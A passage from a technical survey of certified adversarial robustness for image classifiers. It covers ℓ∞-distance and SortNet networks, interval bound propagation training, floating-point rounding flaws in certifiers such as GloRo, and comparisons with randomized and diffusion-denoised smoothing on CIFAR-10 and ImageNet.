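For d = 2 the bound is 1/4, and the function (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1/4 achieves it. For the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image it is 0.4998, while a constant output of 1/2 is never wrong by more than 0.5. The same bound holds for the second largest input, the third largest and so on.

Anil and colleagues had attributed the weakness of such networks to activations like ReLU that shorten the gradient. The new theorem also covers the absolute value, which preserves the gradient, so changing the activation is not enough. The result does not carry over to ℓ2, where a rotation of two features is 1-Lipschitz and turns the absolute value into MaxMin. In ℓ∞, the same rotation can magnify a change by √2.

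The proof needs examples that have different labels but differ in a single value. Photographs of different classes are much further apart, so the theorem sets no limit for CIFAR-10. But it shows that these networks can fail on very simple tasks, and for OR or AND, d + 1 examples are enough to cause the failure.

### What sorting adds

MaxMin, which sorts features in pairs, can output the larger of two features directly. This lets each MaxMin layer double the total change over the d comparisons. A network with M linear layers has M − 1 MaxMin activations between them, so its error in approximating the maximum is at least

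1/2 − 2^(M−2)/d.

Earlier ℓ∞ experiments used at most four layers. For MNIST images, which have 784 pixels, the bound is then 0.495. One such MaxMin network had 97.0% clean accuracy on MNIST but certified only 2.0% of images at a radius of 0.3.

With more layers, a network can find the maximum by a knock-out tournament, which takes 12 rounds for 3,072 values. A depth of order log d is also enough to find the k-th largest value, but some Boolean functions require a depth proportional to d. Zhang and colleagues prove that if a MaxMin network represents a Boolean function, so does a network of the same shape in which each linear neuron has at most one non-zero weight, equal to 1 or −1. That network is a logic circuit made of NOT gates and two-input AND and OR gates. With M layers it has at most 2^(M+1) − 1 gates, but Shannon showed that most Boolean functions of d variables need on the order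 of 2^d/d gates, so M must grow in proportion to d for these functions.

Distance networks need only two layers, because one distance neuron can compute the OR of any selection of inputs and negated inputs. Its weights are −1 for each unnegated input in the selection, 2 for each negated one and 1/2 for the rest, and its bias is −1. An unnegated input is at distance 2 from its weight if it is 1 and at distance 1 if it is 0. These distances are reversed for a negated input, and an unused input is always at distance 1/2. The neuron outputs the largest distance minus 1, which is the OR.

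Every Boolean function is an OR of ANDs, and an AND is the negation of an OR of negated inputs. The first layer can therefore compute these inner ORs, and the second can take the OR of their negations. For example, "exactly one of x₁ and x₂ is 1" needs two first-layer neurons. Neuron A computes "not x₁, or x₂" with weights (2, −1), and neuron B computes "x₁, or not x₂" with weights (−1, 2). The output neuron computes "not A, or not B" with weights (2, 2).

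| Input | A | B | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A two-layer distance network may have to be extremely wide. For the majority function, which is 1 if at least half the inputs are 1, the width of this construction grows exponentially with d. A deeper network can avoid this by sorting.

### The SortNet neuron

A distance neuron uses only the largest of its differences. SortNet uses all of them. Each neuron adds its own bias vector b to the input, applies an activation σ to every entry, sorts the results from largest to smallest, and computes a weighted sum:

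u(x) = w₁z₍₁₎ + w₂z₍₂₎ + … + w_d z₍d₎, with z = σ(x + b) and |w₁| + … + |w_d| ≤ 1.

Here z₍k₎ is the k-th largest entry of z. Each sorted value is 1-Lipschitz in ℓ∞, so the weighted sum is too, and the certified radius is again half the margin. If σ is the absolute value and w is (1, 0, …, 0), this is a distance neuron. If σ leaves its input unchanged, SortNet can reproduce any GroupSort network.

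Sorting thousands of values separately for every neuron would make training very slow. Zhang and colleagues avoid it by fixing the weights as a geometric series,

w_k = (1 − ρ)ρ^(k−1), with 0 ≤ ρ < 1.

During training, each neuron independently sets each entry of z to zero with probability ρ and takes the maximum of the result. The k-th largest entry is the maximum exactly when it is kept and the k − 1 larger ones are set to zero, which has probability (1 − ρ)ρ^(k−1). The expected maximum is therefore the weighted sum. This derivation requires non-negative entries, which the absolute value provides.

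For the entries 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 with ρ = 0.4, the weights are 0.6, 0.24 and 0.096, and the weighted sum is 0.391. The random version returns each entry with probability equal to its weight, and returns 0 in the remaining 6.4% of cases. The estimate is correct on average for one neuron with given inputs, but not for a whole network, because later layers apply nonlinear functions to the noisy values. Zhang and colleagues compare the method to dropout, which switches off random features during training, and suggest that it may also reduce overfitting.

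The table compares the percentages for SortNet and the best distance network on each dataset. The SortNet figures for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and for the last two datasets come from a hybrid with a small conventional network on top. ImageNet64 is ImageNet with all 1,000 classes and images of 64 by 64 pixels.

| Dataset and ℓ∞ radius | Distance network, certified | SortNet, clean | SortNet, certified |
|---|---|---|---|
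| MNIST, 0.1 | 97.95 | 99.01 | 98.14 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 93.20 | 98.46 | 93.40 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 54.12 | 67.72 | 56.94 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 40.06 | 54.84 | 40.39 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 16.31 | 25.69 | 18.18 |
| ImageNet64, 1/255 | not given | 14.79 | 9.54 |

SortNet improves on the distance network everywhere, but by only a third of a percentage point at 8/255. A training epoch on CIFAR-10 takes 14.0 seconds, compared with 18.9 for the distance network. But certifying the test set takes 8.0 seconds instead of 1.7, presumably because the exact weighted sum needs the sorted values.

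The best earlier result on ImageNet64 came from CROWN-IBP, a method for ordinary networks. It certified 8.73% of the images and took 16,269 seconds per epoch. A smaller SortNet hybrid certified 9.02% and took 715 seconds per epoch, about 22 times less. The larger hybrid took 2,192 seconds. Both hybrids had lower clean accuracy than the CROWN-IBP network, which reached 16.23%.

### Interval bound propagation

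Interval bound propagation (IBP) certifies an ordinary network by computing a range for every neuron. If the inputs to a linear layer have centres c and half-widths r, the outputs have centres Wc + b and half-widths |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. IBP then applies ReLU to both ends of each range. The prediction is certified if the correct class has a higher score than every other class even in the worst case.

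For example, suppose x₁ = 0.5, x₂ = 0.15 and the radius is 0.1. The hidden neurons compute ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and ReLU(x₁ − x₂), and the lead of the correct class is the first minus the second.

| Quantity | IBP range | True range |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x₁ + x₂) | 0.45 to 0.85 | 0.45 to 0.85 |
| ReLU(x₁ − x₂) | 0.15 to 0.55 | 0.15 to 0.55 |
| Lead of the correct class | −0.1 to 0.7 | 0.1 to 0.5 |

The hidden ranges are exact, but IBP does not certify the prediction because its lower bound on the lead is negative. The true lead is 2x₂, which is at least 0.1. IBP's worst case would require x₁ to be 0.4 for one neuron and 0.6 for the other. In a deep network, each layer can add errors of this kind.

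Zhang and colleagues cite a 2021 theorem by Mirman, Baader and Vechev on the limits of IBP. It gives a dataset of three points, with different classes more than 2r apart, on which IBP cannot certify every point at radius r for any conventional network. A two-layer distance network can be certified at all three points. As Zhang and colleagues state it, the theorem concerns the largest radius that the data allow. That radius is about 27/255 on CIFAR-10, so the theorem does not explain poor results at 8/255.

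### Training ordinary networks for certification

IBP training replaces the scores in the usual loss with their worst-case values, so the network can learn weights that make the intervals tighter. Training with a tighter bounding method than IBP gives worse networks in practice, although one would expect better ones. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, cite two explanations: tighter methods make the loss discontinuous and harder to minimize, and only IBP training makes the bounds more accurate as the network learns.

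The drawback of pure IBP training is low clean accuracy. Newer methods therefore combine it with adversarial training, which trains on images altered by an attack. MTL-IBP, which De Palma and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses the loss

(1 − α) · (loss on the attacked image) + α · (IBP loss).

The attack gives a lower bound on the worst-case loss, and IBP gives an upper bound. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* uses α = 0.5 at a radius of 8/255 but 0.004 at 2/255, so training at the smaller radius is almost purely adversarial. SABR, a related method, applies IBP to a small box around the attacked image instead of the full norm ball.

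Simple bounds are often too loose for networks trained this way, so researchers use branch and bound, which splits the problem into cases by whether particular ReLU neurons are on or off and bounds each case separately. Given enough time, it always finds the answer, but the time can grow exponentially with network size, so researchers set a time limit for each image.

CTBench, a 2025 benchmark by Mao and colleagues, retuned the main methods by grid search. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, argue that this comparison is still distorted because it uses a single setting for each method, although every method can trade clean accuracy for certified accuracy. They mapped the whole trade-off using an automated search with 300 trials per method and benchmark, and found that both older and newer methods had been poorly tuned. For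 CROWN-IBP, which combines intervals with tighter linear bounds, they found settings that raised both accuracies at 2/255 by more than five points over the originally published results.

The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracies as percentages. CC-Dist, from *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, also trains the network to imitate the internal features of an adversarially trained one. The rows marked "2026 search" come from Kaulen and colleagues, who also list the CTBench scores.

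| Network | Clean, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | Clean, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SortNet | 67.72 | 56.94 | 54.84 | 40.39 |
| IBP, 2026 search | 69.18 | 55.99 | 50.98 | 35.35 |
| CROWN-IBP, 2026 search | 76.33 | 60.94 | 52.47 | 34.41 |
| SABR, 2026 search | 80.15 | 64.44 | 54.93 | 34.96 |
| MTL-IBP, original | 80.11 | 63.24 | 53.35 | 35.44 |
| MTL-IBP, CTBench | 78.82 | 64.41 | 54.28 | 35.41 |
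| MTL-IBP, 2026 search | 79.87 | 64.54 | 54.18 | 35.27 |
| CC-Dist | 81.55 | 64.60 | 55.13 | 35.52 |

The differences among the top ReLU networks at 2/255 are too small to rank them by certified accuracy. Over six training runs, CC-Dist averaged 64.43%, with a 95% confidence interval of ±0.24. Melis and colleagues report that AD-CERT achieves state-of-the-art certified accuracy for ReLU networks on several benchmarks. AD-CERT trains the network to match a robust network's class probabilities instead of its features.

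Most of the ReLU scores are probably somewhat too high, because researchers commonly choose training settings on the test images. When Kaulen and colleagues chose the settings on separate validation images, the trade-offs were worse for every method at 2/255 and almost always at 8/255. Part of the drop may come from setting aside a fifth of the training images for validation.

### Who leads at each radius

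At 2/255, ordinary networks have a certified accuracy almost eight points higher than SortNet's, mainly because they classify more images correctly. SortNet certifies 84% of the images it classifies correctly, compared with 79% for CC-Dist. Fully connected SortNets lack the convolutions that help ordinary networks with images, and Zhang and colleagues suggest convolutional versions as future work.

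This lead depends on long verification. With a limit of ten minutes per image, certifying the CIFAR-10 test set at 2/255 takes an estimated 30 hours for CC-Dist, about six times as long as training it. SortNet takes eight seconds, though on a different graphics card. Without branch and bound, the original MTL-IBP network certifies 51.35% of the images, fewer than SortNet, although a network tuned for fast verification might do better. When Kaulen and colleagues cut their time limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds, the total time to verify their selected MTL-IBP networks at 2/255 fell from 1,311 to 208 hours, and the best trade-offs stayed the same.

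Ordinary networks also lead on larger datasets at radius 1/255. On Tiny ImageNet, the best MTL-IBP network from the 2026 search certifies 30.67%, compared with SortNet's 18.18%. On ImageNet64, CC-Dist certifies 13.96% and SortNet 9.54%, but verifying CC-Dist on all 50,000 test images would take about two weeks.

At 8/255, SortNet leads CC-Dist by almost five points of certified accuracy, with about the same clean accuracy. Even a perfect verifier could not close this gap, because CC-Dist keeps only 36.80% accuracy under AutoAttack, just over one point above its certified accuracy. ReLU results at this radius have barely improved since a 2021 version of IBP training certified 34.97%, and Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress has stalled. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* suggests that ReLU networks may have fundamental limitations at this radius, and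 notes that generated training images can raise SortNet's accuracy further.

The adversarially trained network that CC-Dist imitates keeps 41.62% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, only 1.2 points above SortNet's certified accuracy. That network has much higher clean accuracy than SortNet, at 78.16%, but branch and bound could not certify it on any of the first 500 test images.

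## Whether the certificates survive computer arithmetic

The proofs behind these certificates assume exact arithmetic, but computers round almost every result. The usual 32-bit format keeps 24 significant binary digits, so each operation can be off by about six parts in 100 million. Murray distinguishes rounding errors in the network, which can make its scores slightly wrong, from those in the certifier, which can make the computed radius slightly too large. Some certifiers also use approximate algorithms, which can overstate a radius even without rounding.

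| Method | Main exposure |
|---|---|
| CPL and GloRo-controlled networks such as LiResNet | Power iteration underestimates a singular value |
| SOC and LipNeXt | A truncated series leaves layers slightly off orthogonal |
| Cayley, AOL, SLL and ℓ∞-distance layers | Rounding only |
| Splitting noise | The base classifier votes differently on identical images |
| Gaussian smoothing | Rounding alters the noise and the noisy images |

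### Power iteration and Gram iteration

CPL and GloRo use power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a random vector v by MᵀM and then estimates the largest singular value of M as ‖Mv‖/‖v‖. This ratio is the factor by which M stretches one vector, so it can never exceed the true value. A certifier that stops early therefore underestimates the singular value and overstates the radius.

Delattre, Barthélemy and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration*, approach the same number from above. Gram iteration starts from M₀ = M and computes Mₖ₊₁ = MₖᵀMₖ, which squares every singular value. The Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of squared entries, also equals the square root of the sum of squared singular values, so it is never smaller than the largest of them. After n steps, therefore,

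‖M‖₂ ≤ ‖Mₙ‖_F^(1/2ⁿ).

The bound tightens quickly because repeated squaring makes the largest singular value dominate the sum. The table compares the two methods on M = [[3, 0], [0, 2]], whose largest singular value is 3, with power iteration starting from (1, 1).

| Steps | Power iteration | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.550 | 3.606 |
| 1 | 2.859 | 3.138 |
| 2 | 2.969 | 3.014 |
| 3 | 2.994 | 3.0003 |

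Using 2.550 would overstate the radius by 18%. If the starting vector were (0, 1), power iteration would return 2 at every step and overstate the radius by 50%. A random starting vector almost never points in exactly that direction, but one that comes close delays convergence. The errors also multiply across layers, so underestimating the norm of each of 12 layers by 1% overstates the radius by 13%.

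Delattre and colleagues compared the methods on 100 random matrices of size 2,000 by 1,000. Gram iteration converged to numerical precision in fewer than 15 steps every time, while power iteration sometimes needed 5,000. Power iteration's average estimate was below the true value at every number of steps they measured. In a trained ResNet18, a published upper bound that relies on power iteration gave 2.03 for one layer, which is below the reference value of 2.05.

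Gram iteration takes more computation than power iteration because it multiplies whole matrices rather than a matrix and a vector. Delattre and colleagues reduce this work for convolutions that wrap around at the edges by treating each frequency separately. *Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers with Circular and Zero Paddings* (2024) extends the method to zero padding. Another way to save computation is to train with power iteration and use Gram iteration only for the final certificates.

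### Layers that are slightly off orthogonal

Truncating SOC's series hardly affects the certified radius. A 32-block LipNeXt network applies 96 orthogonal factors (R, its transpose and M in each block). If each factor drifted by the maximum 0.02% within an epoch, the network's Lipschitz constant could reach 1.019 before Hu and colleagues correct the drift at the end of the epoch.

Low precision could matter more. The bfloat16 format keeps eight significant binary digits, so rounding a weight to it can change the weight by up to 0.4%. If rounding left each of the 96 factors with a largest singular value of 1.003, the network's Lipschitz constant could reach 1.33, and certificates that assume a constant of 1 could be a third too large.

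The remedy is to compute an upper bound on the largest singular value of each final weight matrix and divide the margin by the product of these bounds. Every bfloat16 number converts exactly to a 64-bit one, so the check can use high precision even if training used bfloat16. The same check suits Parseval networks, an early method that only penalizes deviations from orthogonality. Brau and colleagues explain that such a penalty brings the weights close to orthogonal but does not strictly limit the Lipschitz constant.

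Programming mistakes can cause larger deviations than any of these approximations. The ECO code that Prach and colleagues rejected may not be the only case. Boissin, Mamalet and colleagues (2026) present *Orthogonium*, a library of orthogonal and 1-Lipschitz layers, and report that their tests found critical errors in existing implementations.

### A formally verified certifier

Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found three ways to obtain false certificates from the reference GloRo code.

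The first flaw is in its power iteration. After each step, the code should divide the vector by its length, but it first adds 10⁻⁹ to the length to avoid dividing by zero. If the layer's weights are small, this added term is larger than the length, so the vector shrinks from step to step and the estimate is too low.

To exploit this, Tobler and colleagues trained an ordinary MNIST network with no special robustness, then repeatedly halved the weights of the second-to-last layer and doubled those of the last. The two changes cancel, so the network and its true Lipschitz constant stay essentially the same. But the GloRo code reported that 98.42% of the 10,000 test images were both correctly classified and certified at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58. Tobler and colleagues found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the certified images.

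The second flaw is that when the code looks for the strongest rival of the predicted class, it discards every class whose score equals the top score. If all scores are equal, no rival remains and the code certifies the prediction at any radius, although the input lies on a decision boundary. An attacker who knows the weights can find such inputs by gradient descent. The third flaw is that for extremely small weights, the computed Lipschitz constant rounds to zero, so the code again certifies everything.

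Tobler and colleagues then wrote a new certifier in Dafny, a language whose verifier checks a mathematical proof that the code meets its specification. Their program uses Gram iteration and exact fractions. It shortens long fractions to keep the computation manageable, but adds a bound on the resulting error. The program computes the Lipschitz bounds once per network. The table shows how long this takes and the resulting certified accuracy.

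| Dataset and ℓ2 radius | Time for the bounds | Certified accuracy (%) | Change from GloRo code (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 17 minutes | 95.40 | −0.01 |
| Fashion MNIST, 0.25 | 20 minutes | 79.54 | −0.03 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.141 | 19 hours | 35.95 | −0.22 |

After that, each certificate takes about 8 milliseconds. The small differences in the last column suggest that the reference code is nearly right for networks that nobody has manipulated. A bigger drawback of verification is that the certifier accepts only fully connected ReLU networks without bias terms, and the CIFAR-10 network has a clean accuracy of just 57.7%. The proof also assumes that the network itself runs in exact arithmetic.

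### When the network rounds

Murray tested whether that last assumption matters. A network that rounds is not Lipschitz, because its output can jump by a fixed amount between two inputs that are arbitrarily close. So the certificate's safety margin may not absorb rounding errors, even though a global Lipschitz constant usually overstates how fast the scores can change.

Murray found false certificates for the three networks in the table, but only at radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. A search among ordinary 8-bit images found no counterexamples at the radii in the table. When the networks ran in 16-bit arithmetic, false certificates appeared at radii of up to about 0.009, still far below the benchmark radii.

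Murray then altered the MNIST network to make rounding matter, adding one million to every neuron in the last hidden layer and cancelling it with the biases of the output layer. In exact arithmetic this changes almost nothing, and the Lipschitz constant stays the same because it does not depend on biases. But near one million, neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers are 0.0625 apart, so rounding errors can exceed the differences between class scores.

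The altered network kept 98.33% accuracy, and the exact-arithmetic method still certified 9,549 test images at radius 0.3. Murray found counterexamples for 24 of them. For a CIFAR-10 network altered in the same way, 370 certificates (7.9%) were false. Rounding is therefore a minor concern for people who train their own networks in 32-bit arithmetic, but a real one for people who download a network from an untrusted source.

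Murray's solution is to certify a prediction only if its lead over each rival exceeds

Lε + E₀ + E₁,

where L is the Lipschitz constant of the gap between the two scores and ε is the radius. E₀ bounds the rounding error in that gap at the original input, and E₁ bounds it at every input within the radius. The bounds grow from layer to layer. Each layer multiplies the earlier error by roughly its largest singular value and adds a new error proportional to the size of its inputs.

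The new test rejected every certificate that Murray had shown to be false. In 32-bit arithmetic, it lowered certified accuracy only slightly on MNIST, from 95.40% to 95.17%, but more than halved it on CIFAR-10, from 35.95% to 16.96%. Measuring the actual rounding errors with a 64-bit copy of the network raised the CIFAR-10 figure to 27.52%. The remaining loss probably comes more from conservative bounds than from real errors, since the search had found no false certificates at this radius. The test doesn't lower certified accuracy if the network itself runs in 64-bit arithmetic, but it can't certify any inputs in 16-bit arithmetic.

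Murray also replaced the exact fractions in Gram iteration with 64-bit arithmetic and a bound on its rounding error. The CIFAR-10 bounds then took 19.5 seconds to compute. Machine-checked proofs cover the theory, but not the Python program that applies it.

Even a correct formula can give a radius that is slightly too large when a computer evaluates it. In *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) searched for adversarial changes barely shorter than the computed radius. They succeeded in up to 15% of attempts on an unmodified MNIST network when they measured the change's length in ordinary computer arithmetic, and less often when they bounded its true length. Some of these changes are shorter than the radius only in the 13th decimal place, so they disprove the exact claim but pose no practical threat. Jin and colleagues warn against just subtracting a small safety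 margin, because the error depends on the model and the data. They recommend interval arithmetic, which rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up.

No one seems to have published a rounding-error analysis for ℓ∞-distance networks, but a rough one is simple. Taking absolute values and maxima involves no rounding, so each neuron rounds only when it subtracts a weight and when it adds its bias. If all values stay below 16, each of these two steps adds an error of at most 0.0000005 in 32-bit arithmetic. The layers do not magnify earlier errors, so after six layers a score is off by at most 0.000006. A certificate involves two scores at each of two inputs, so reducing the margin by 0.000024 covers all the errors. A radius of 8/255 requires a margin of 0.063, which is more than 2,000 times that reduction.

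### Votes and noise

Rounding inside the network does not invalidate the certificates from splitting noise, because the proof holds for any base classifier, including one that rounds, as long as identical noisy images receive identical votes. The inputs must also lie on the fixed levels. Each split point is then half the gap between levels, or about 0.002, from the nearest possible input value, so rounding cannot put a value on the wrong side.

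Identical votes are harder to guarantee. A network that leaves dropout switched on can answer differently each time. Even without deliberate randomness, computers may add the same numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding and can flip a close vote. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) describes networks built to mislead verifiers by detecting the order and precision of the arithmetic. The paper does not cover splitting noise, but a base classifier of this kind would break the guarantee if the arithmetic changed between runs. Each vote that can flip on an identical image has the same effect as a one-level change to the input, reducing the certified radius by 1/255. A few unstable votes out of 3,091 would therefore hardly matter, if someone can bound their number.

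Gaussian smoothing is more vulnerable to rounding because its proof relies on the noisy copies of two nearby images being hard to tell apart, and rounding can leave traces of the original image in a noisy copy's last digits. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) constructs a classifier that uses these traces. Standard smoothing certified an ℓ2 radius of 3 for all 1,000 CIFAR-10 images tested, although a change of length at most 1 altered every prediction.

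Their repair rounds each noisy image to a fixed grid, which removes the traces. To avoid rounding errors in the noise, they draw the grid values directly, using random integers and probabilities computed to high precision. The certificate remains probabilistic. If all test images share the same noise samples, certification takes 9.87 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, compared with 9.82 for the standard method. Drawing fresh noise for every image raises the repaired method's time to 31.70 seconds.

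The repair changed certified accuracy by at most one percentage point at any radius across three sets of ordinary CIFAR-10 networks, each tested on 500 images.

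## Accuracy and running cost against randomized smoothing

Deterministic and smoothing certificates can both be trusted with suitable safeguards against rounding, so the choice between them depends mainly on how many images they certify and how much computing they need. The table compares them on CIFAR-10 at the closest radii for which both have results. A run is one pass of one input through the network.

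| Norm | Method | Runs per certificate | Guarantee | Limits on the network | Training | Certified accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | Splitting noise (DSSN) | up to 3,091 | certain | none, but inputs must have 256 levels | one network per noise level | 63.1 at 1, 36.5 at 4 |
| ℓ1 | Uniform noise | 100,064 | 99.9% | none | one network per noise level | 60.4 at 1, 27.1 at 4 |
| ℓ2 | LipNeXt | 1 | certain | 1-Lipschitz layers only | from scratch | 55.8 at 0.42 |
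| ℓ2 | Gaussian noise (2019) | 100,100 | 99.9% | none | one network per noise level | 68.2 at 0.435 |
| ℓ∞ | SortNet | 1 | certain | sorting neurons | from scratch | 56.9 at 2/255, 40.4 at 8/255 |
| ℓ∞ | ReLU network (CC-Dist) | bounds, then up to 10 minutes of search | certain | small enough to search | certified training | 64.6 at 2/255, 35.5 at 8/255 |
| ℓ∞ | Gaussian noise, converted from ℓ2 | 100,100 | 99.9% | none | one network per noise level | 68.2 at 2/255, 25 at 8/255 |

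In ℓ1, the deterministic method is faster and more accurate, although extra training data lets uniform noise match its accuracy at radii of 1 and below. In ℓ2, a smoothed classifier that Salman and colleagues trained in 2019 beats the best deterministic network of 2026 by 12 points at a radius of about 0.42. In ℓ∞, smoothing is more accurate at a radius of 2/255, but SortNet is 15 points ahead at 8/255.

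### Gaussian smoothing since 2019

Cohen and colleagues trained their base classifiers on noisy images. Salman and colleagues also attacked the smoothed classifier during training and trained the base classifier on the resulting images. Both methods need a separate network for each noise level. *Denoised Smoothing* (Salman, Sun and colleagues, 2020) avoids this by passing each noisy copy through a denoiser and then an ordinary pretrained classifier. The certificate stays valid because the denoiser and classifier together form the base classifier, which may be any function.

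In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) used a diffusion model as the denoiser. A diffusion model generates images by removing noise in many steps, and it learns to do so by predicting the noise in images of the form

√a · x + √(1 − a) · ε,

where ε is standard Gaussian noise and a falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the step number rises. Smoothing produces x + σε instead. To match the two, one picks the step at which (1 − a)/a = σ² and multiplies the noisy copy by √a. With σ = 0.5, measured on the model's own pixel scale, a is 0.8. If the model predicts the noise as ε̂, subtracting it and undoing the scaling gives

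x + σ(ε − ε̂).

Single-step denoising takes one pass through the diffusion model, while removing the noise gradually would take many passes and accumulate errors. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) adds that extra denoising steps introduce more randomness. Taking five votes per noisy copy instead of one reduced the effect of this randomness and raised certified accuracy, but lowered clean accuracy.

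The remaining error, σ(ε − ε̂), can push an image outside the range of images the classifier was trained on. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, train the classifier on the worst such errors. They draw random noise, adjust it with a gradient step that increases the classifier's loss, denoise the image and train on the result. The table gives the certified accuracies they list for CIFAR-10, in per cent, all with a ResNet-110 classifier.

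| Method | ℓ2 radius 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | 61.0 | 43.0 | 32.0 | 22.0 |
| Salman and colleagues, 2019 | 74.9 | 63.4 | 51.9 | 39.6 |
| Diffusion denoising, pretrained classifier | 61.4 | 45.2 | 30.6 | 23.0 |
| Diffusion denoising, fine-tuned classifier | 69.6 | 57.0 | 48.8 | 42.8 |
| Training on the worst errors | 69.6 | 62.8 | 54.6 | 46.6 |

Without any classifier training, diffusion denoising only matches the results of Cohen and colleagues. Fine-tuning the classifier on denoised images improves the results a lot, and training on the worst errors improves them further at radii of 0.5 and above. At 0.25, the 2019 method of Salman and colleagues is still the best in this list.

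On ImageNet, the same three versions of diffusion denoising certify 54%, 59% and 64% of images at radius 1. The last figure is the highest in these comparisons, but Hedayatnia and colleagues tested only 100 images, so its margin of error is about nine points either way. *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (2025) also reports better results than diffusion denoising on ImageNet, especially at large radii, while using about as much computation as smoothing without a diffusion model. Lin and colleagues' 2026 figures are not comparable because their method approximates the votes instead of counting them.

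### Who leads in ℓ2

In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) measured diffusion denoising with larger classifiers, without fine-tuning them. The table shows certified accuracy in per cent, using 10,000 noisy copies of each image.

| Dataset and noise level | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, σ = 0.25 | 86.6 | 57.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10, σ = 0.5 | 73.5 | 49.5 | 28.6 | 11.2 | 0 |
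| CIFAR-10, σ = 1 | 48.0 | 32.2 | 19.3 | 10.3 | 4.9 |
| ImageNet, σ = 0.5 | 74.4 | 64.4 | 52.4 | 34.8 | 0 |
| ImageNet, σ = 1 | 56.0 | 47.8 | 37.4 | 29.4 | 24.0 |

The zeros arise because sampling limits the certified radius. Even when all 10,000 noisy copies receive the same label, the radius is only 3.20σ, which is 0.80 at σ = 0.25 and 1.60 at σ = 0.5.

On ImageNet, smoothing certifies 52.4% of images at radius 1, while the largest LipNeXt certifies 22.4%. Smoothing certifies slightly more images at radius 2 than LipNeXt does at radius 1. Smoothing also leads at every radius up to 0.5, because its certified accuracy at 0.5 (64.4%) is higher than LipNeXt's best clean accuracy (57.0%).

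On CIFAR-10, which method certifies more images depends on the radius. LipNeXt certifies 81.7% at 36/255 (0.141). Smoothing papers seldom report this radius, but linear interpolation between the published values on either side gives about 79% for the network of Salman and colleagues and 78% for diffusion denoising at σ = 0.25. LipNeXt may therefore have a small lead there, although the interpolation could be off by several points and better smoothed classifiers may exist. Without generated training images, LipNeXt certifies only 73.2% at this radius and loses its apparent lead. At 72/255 (0.282), LipNeXt certifies 68.6%. The smoothed classifier from 2019 reaches almost the same accuracy at 0.435, so smoothing is probably ahead at 0.282.

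### How fair the comparison is

Pretraining gives smoothing a large advantage on ImageNet. Sun and colleagues used a BEiT transformer; the large BEiT model has an accuracy of 88.6% on images without noise. Such models typically learn from ImageNet-22k, which has about 14 million photographs, before specializing in the benchmark's 1,000 classes. LipNeXt learned only from the benchmark's 1.3 million training images. It cannot use BEiT's weights because they do not satisfy its constraints. Hu and colleagues leave training LipNeXt on large collections of captioned images to future work, so nobody knows how much of the gap more data would close.

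Model size doesn't explain the gap. The denoiser and classifier that Sun and colleagues used on ImageNet have 857 million parameters together, compared with two billion for the largest LipNeXt. On CIFAR-10 they have 137 million, compared with 512 million. Within smoothing, certified accuracy depends heavily on the classifier. With the same diffusion model, a pretrained ResNet-110 certified 45.2% of CIFAR-10 images at radius 0.5, while the much larger vision transformer used by Sun and colleagues certified 57.0%.

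Small test sets add uncertainty to the smoothing results. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* uses 250 ImageNet images, each from a different class. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* uses 500 images from ImageNet and 1,000 from CIFAR-10. For an accuracy near 50%, the margin of error is about six points with 250 images, four with 500 and three with 1,000. Deterministic networks can be tested on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, which reduces the margin to less than half a point. The ImageNet gap at radius 1 is far too large to be sampling error, but many of the differences between smoothing methods are small enough to be.

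Tables of smoothing results can also combine several classifiers. In Sun and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results, the best noise level σ is 0.25 at radius 0.5, 0.5 at radius 1 and 1 at radius 2. A working system has to use one noise level, and at σ = 1 its clean accuracy is only 48%. This matters less on ImageNet, where σ = 0.5 is best at every listed radius up to 1.5. The deterministic results have the same problem. Hu and colleagues trained separate networks for radii of 36/255 and 1, and the second's clean accuracy is 16 points lower. DSSN's results also use the best noise level for each radius.

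Sun and colleagues try to remove this restriction by choosing the noise level separately for each image. The usual proof fails if the noise level changes within the certified ball, so they use a second smoothed classifier to predict the best noise level and certify that this choice stays constant within a distance R₁. If the class at that noise level also stays constant within R₂, the prediction is certified within the smaller of the two distances.

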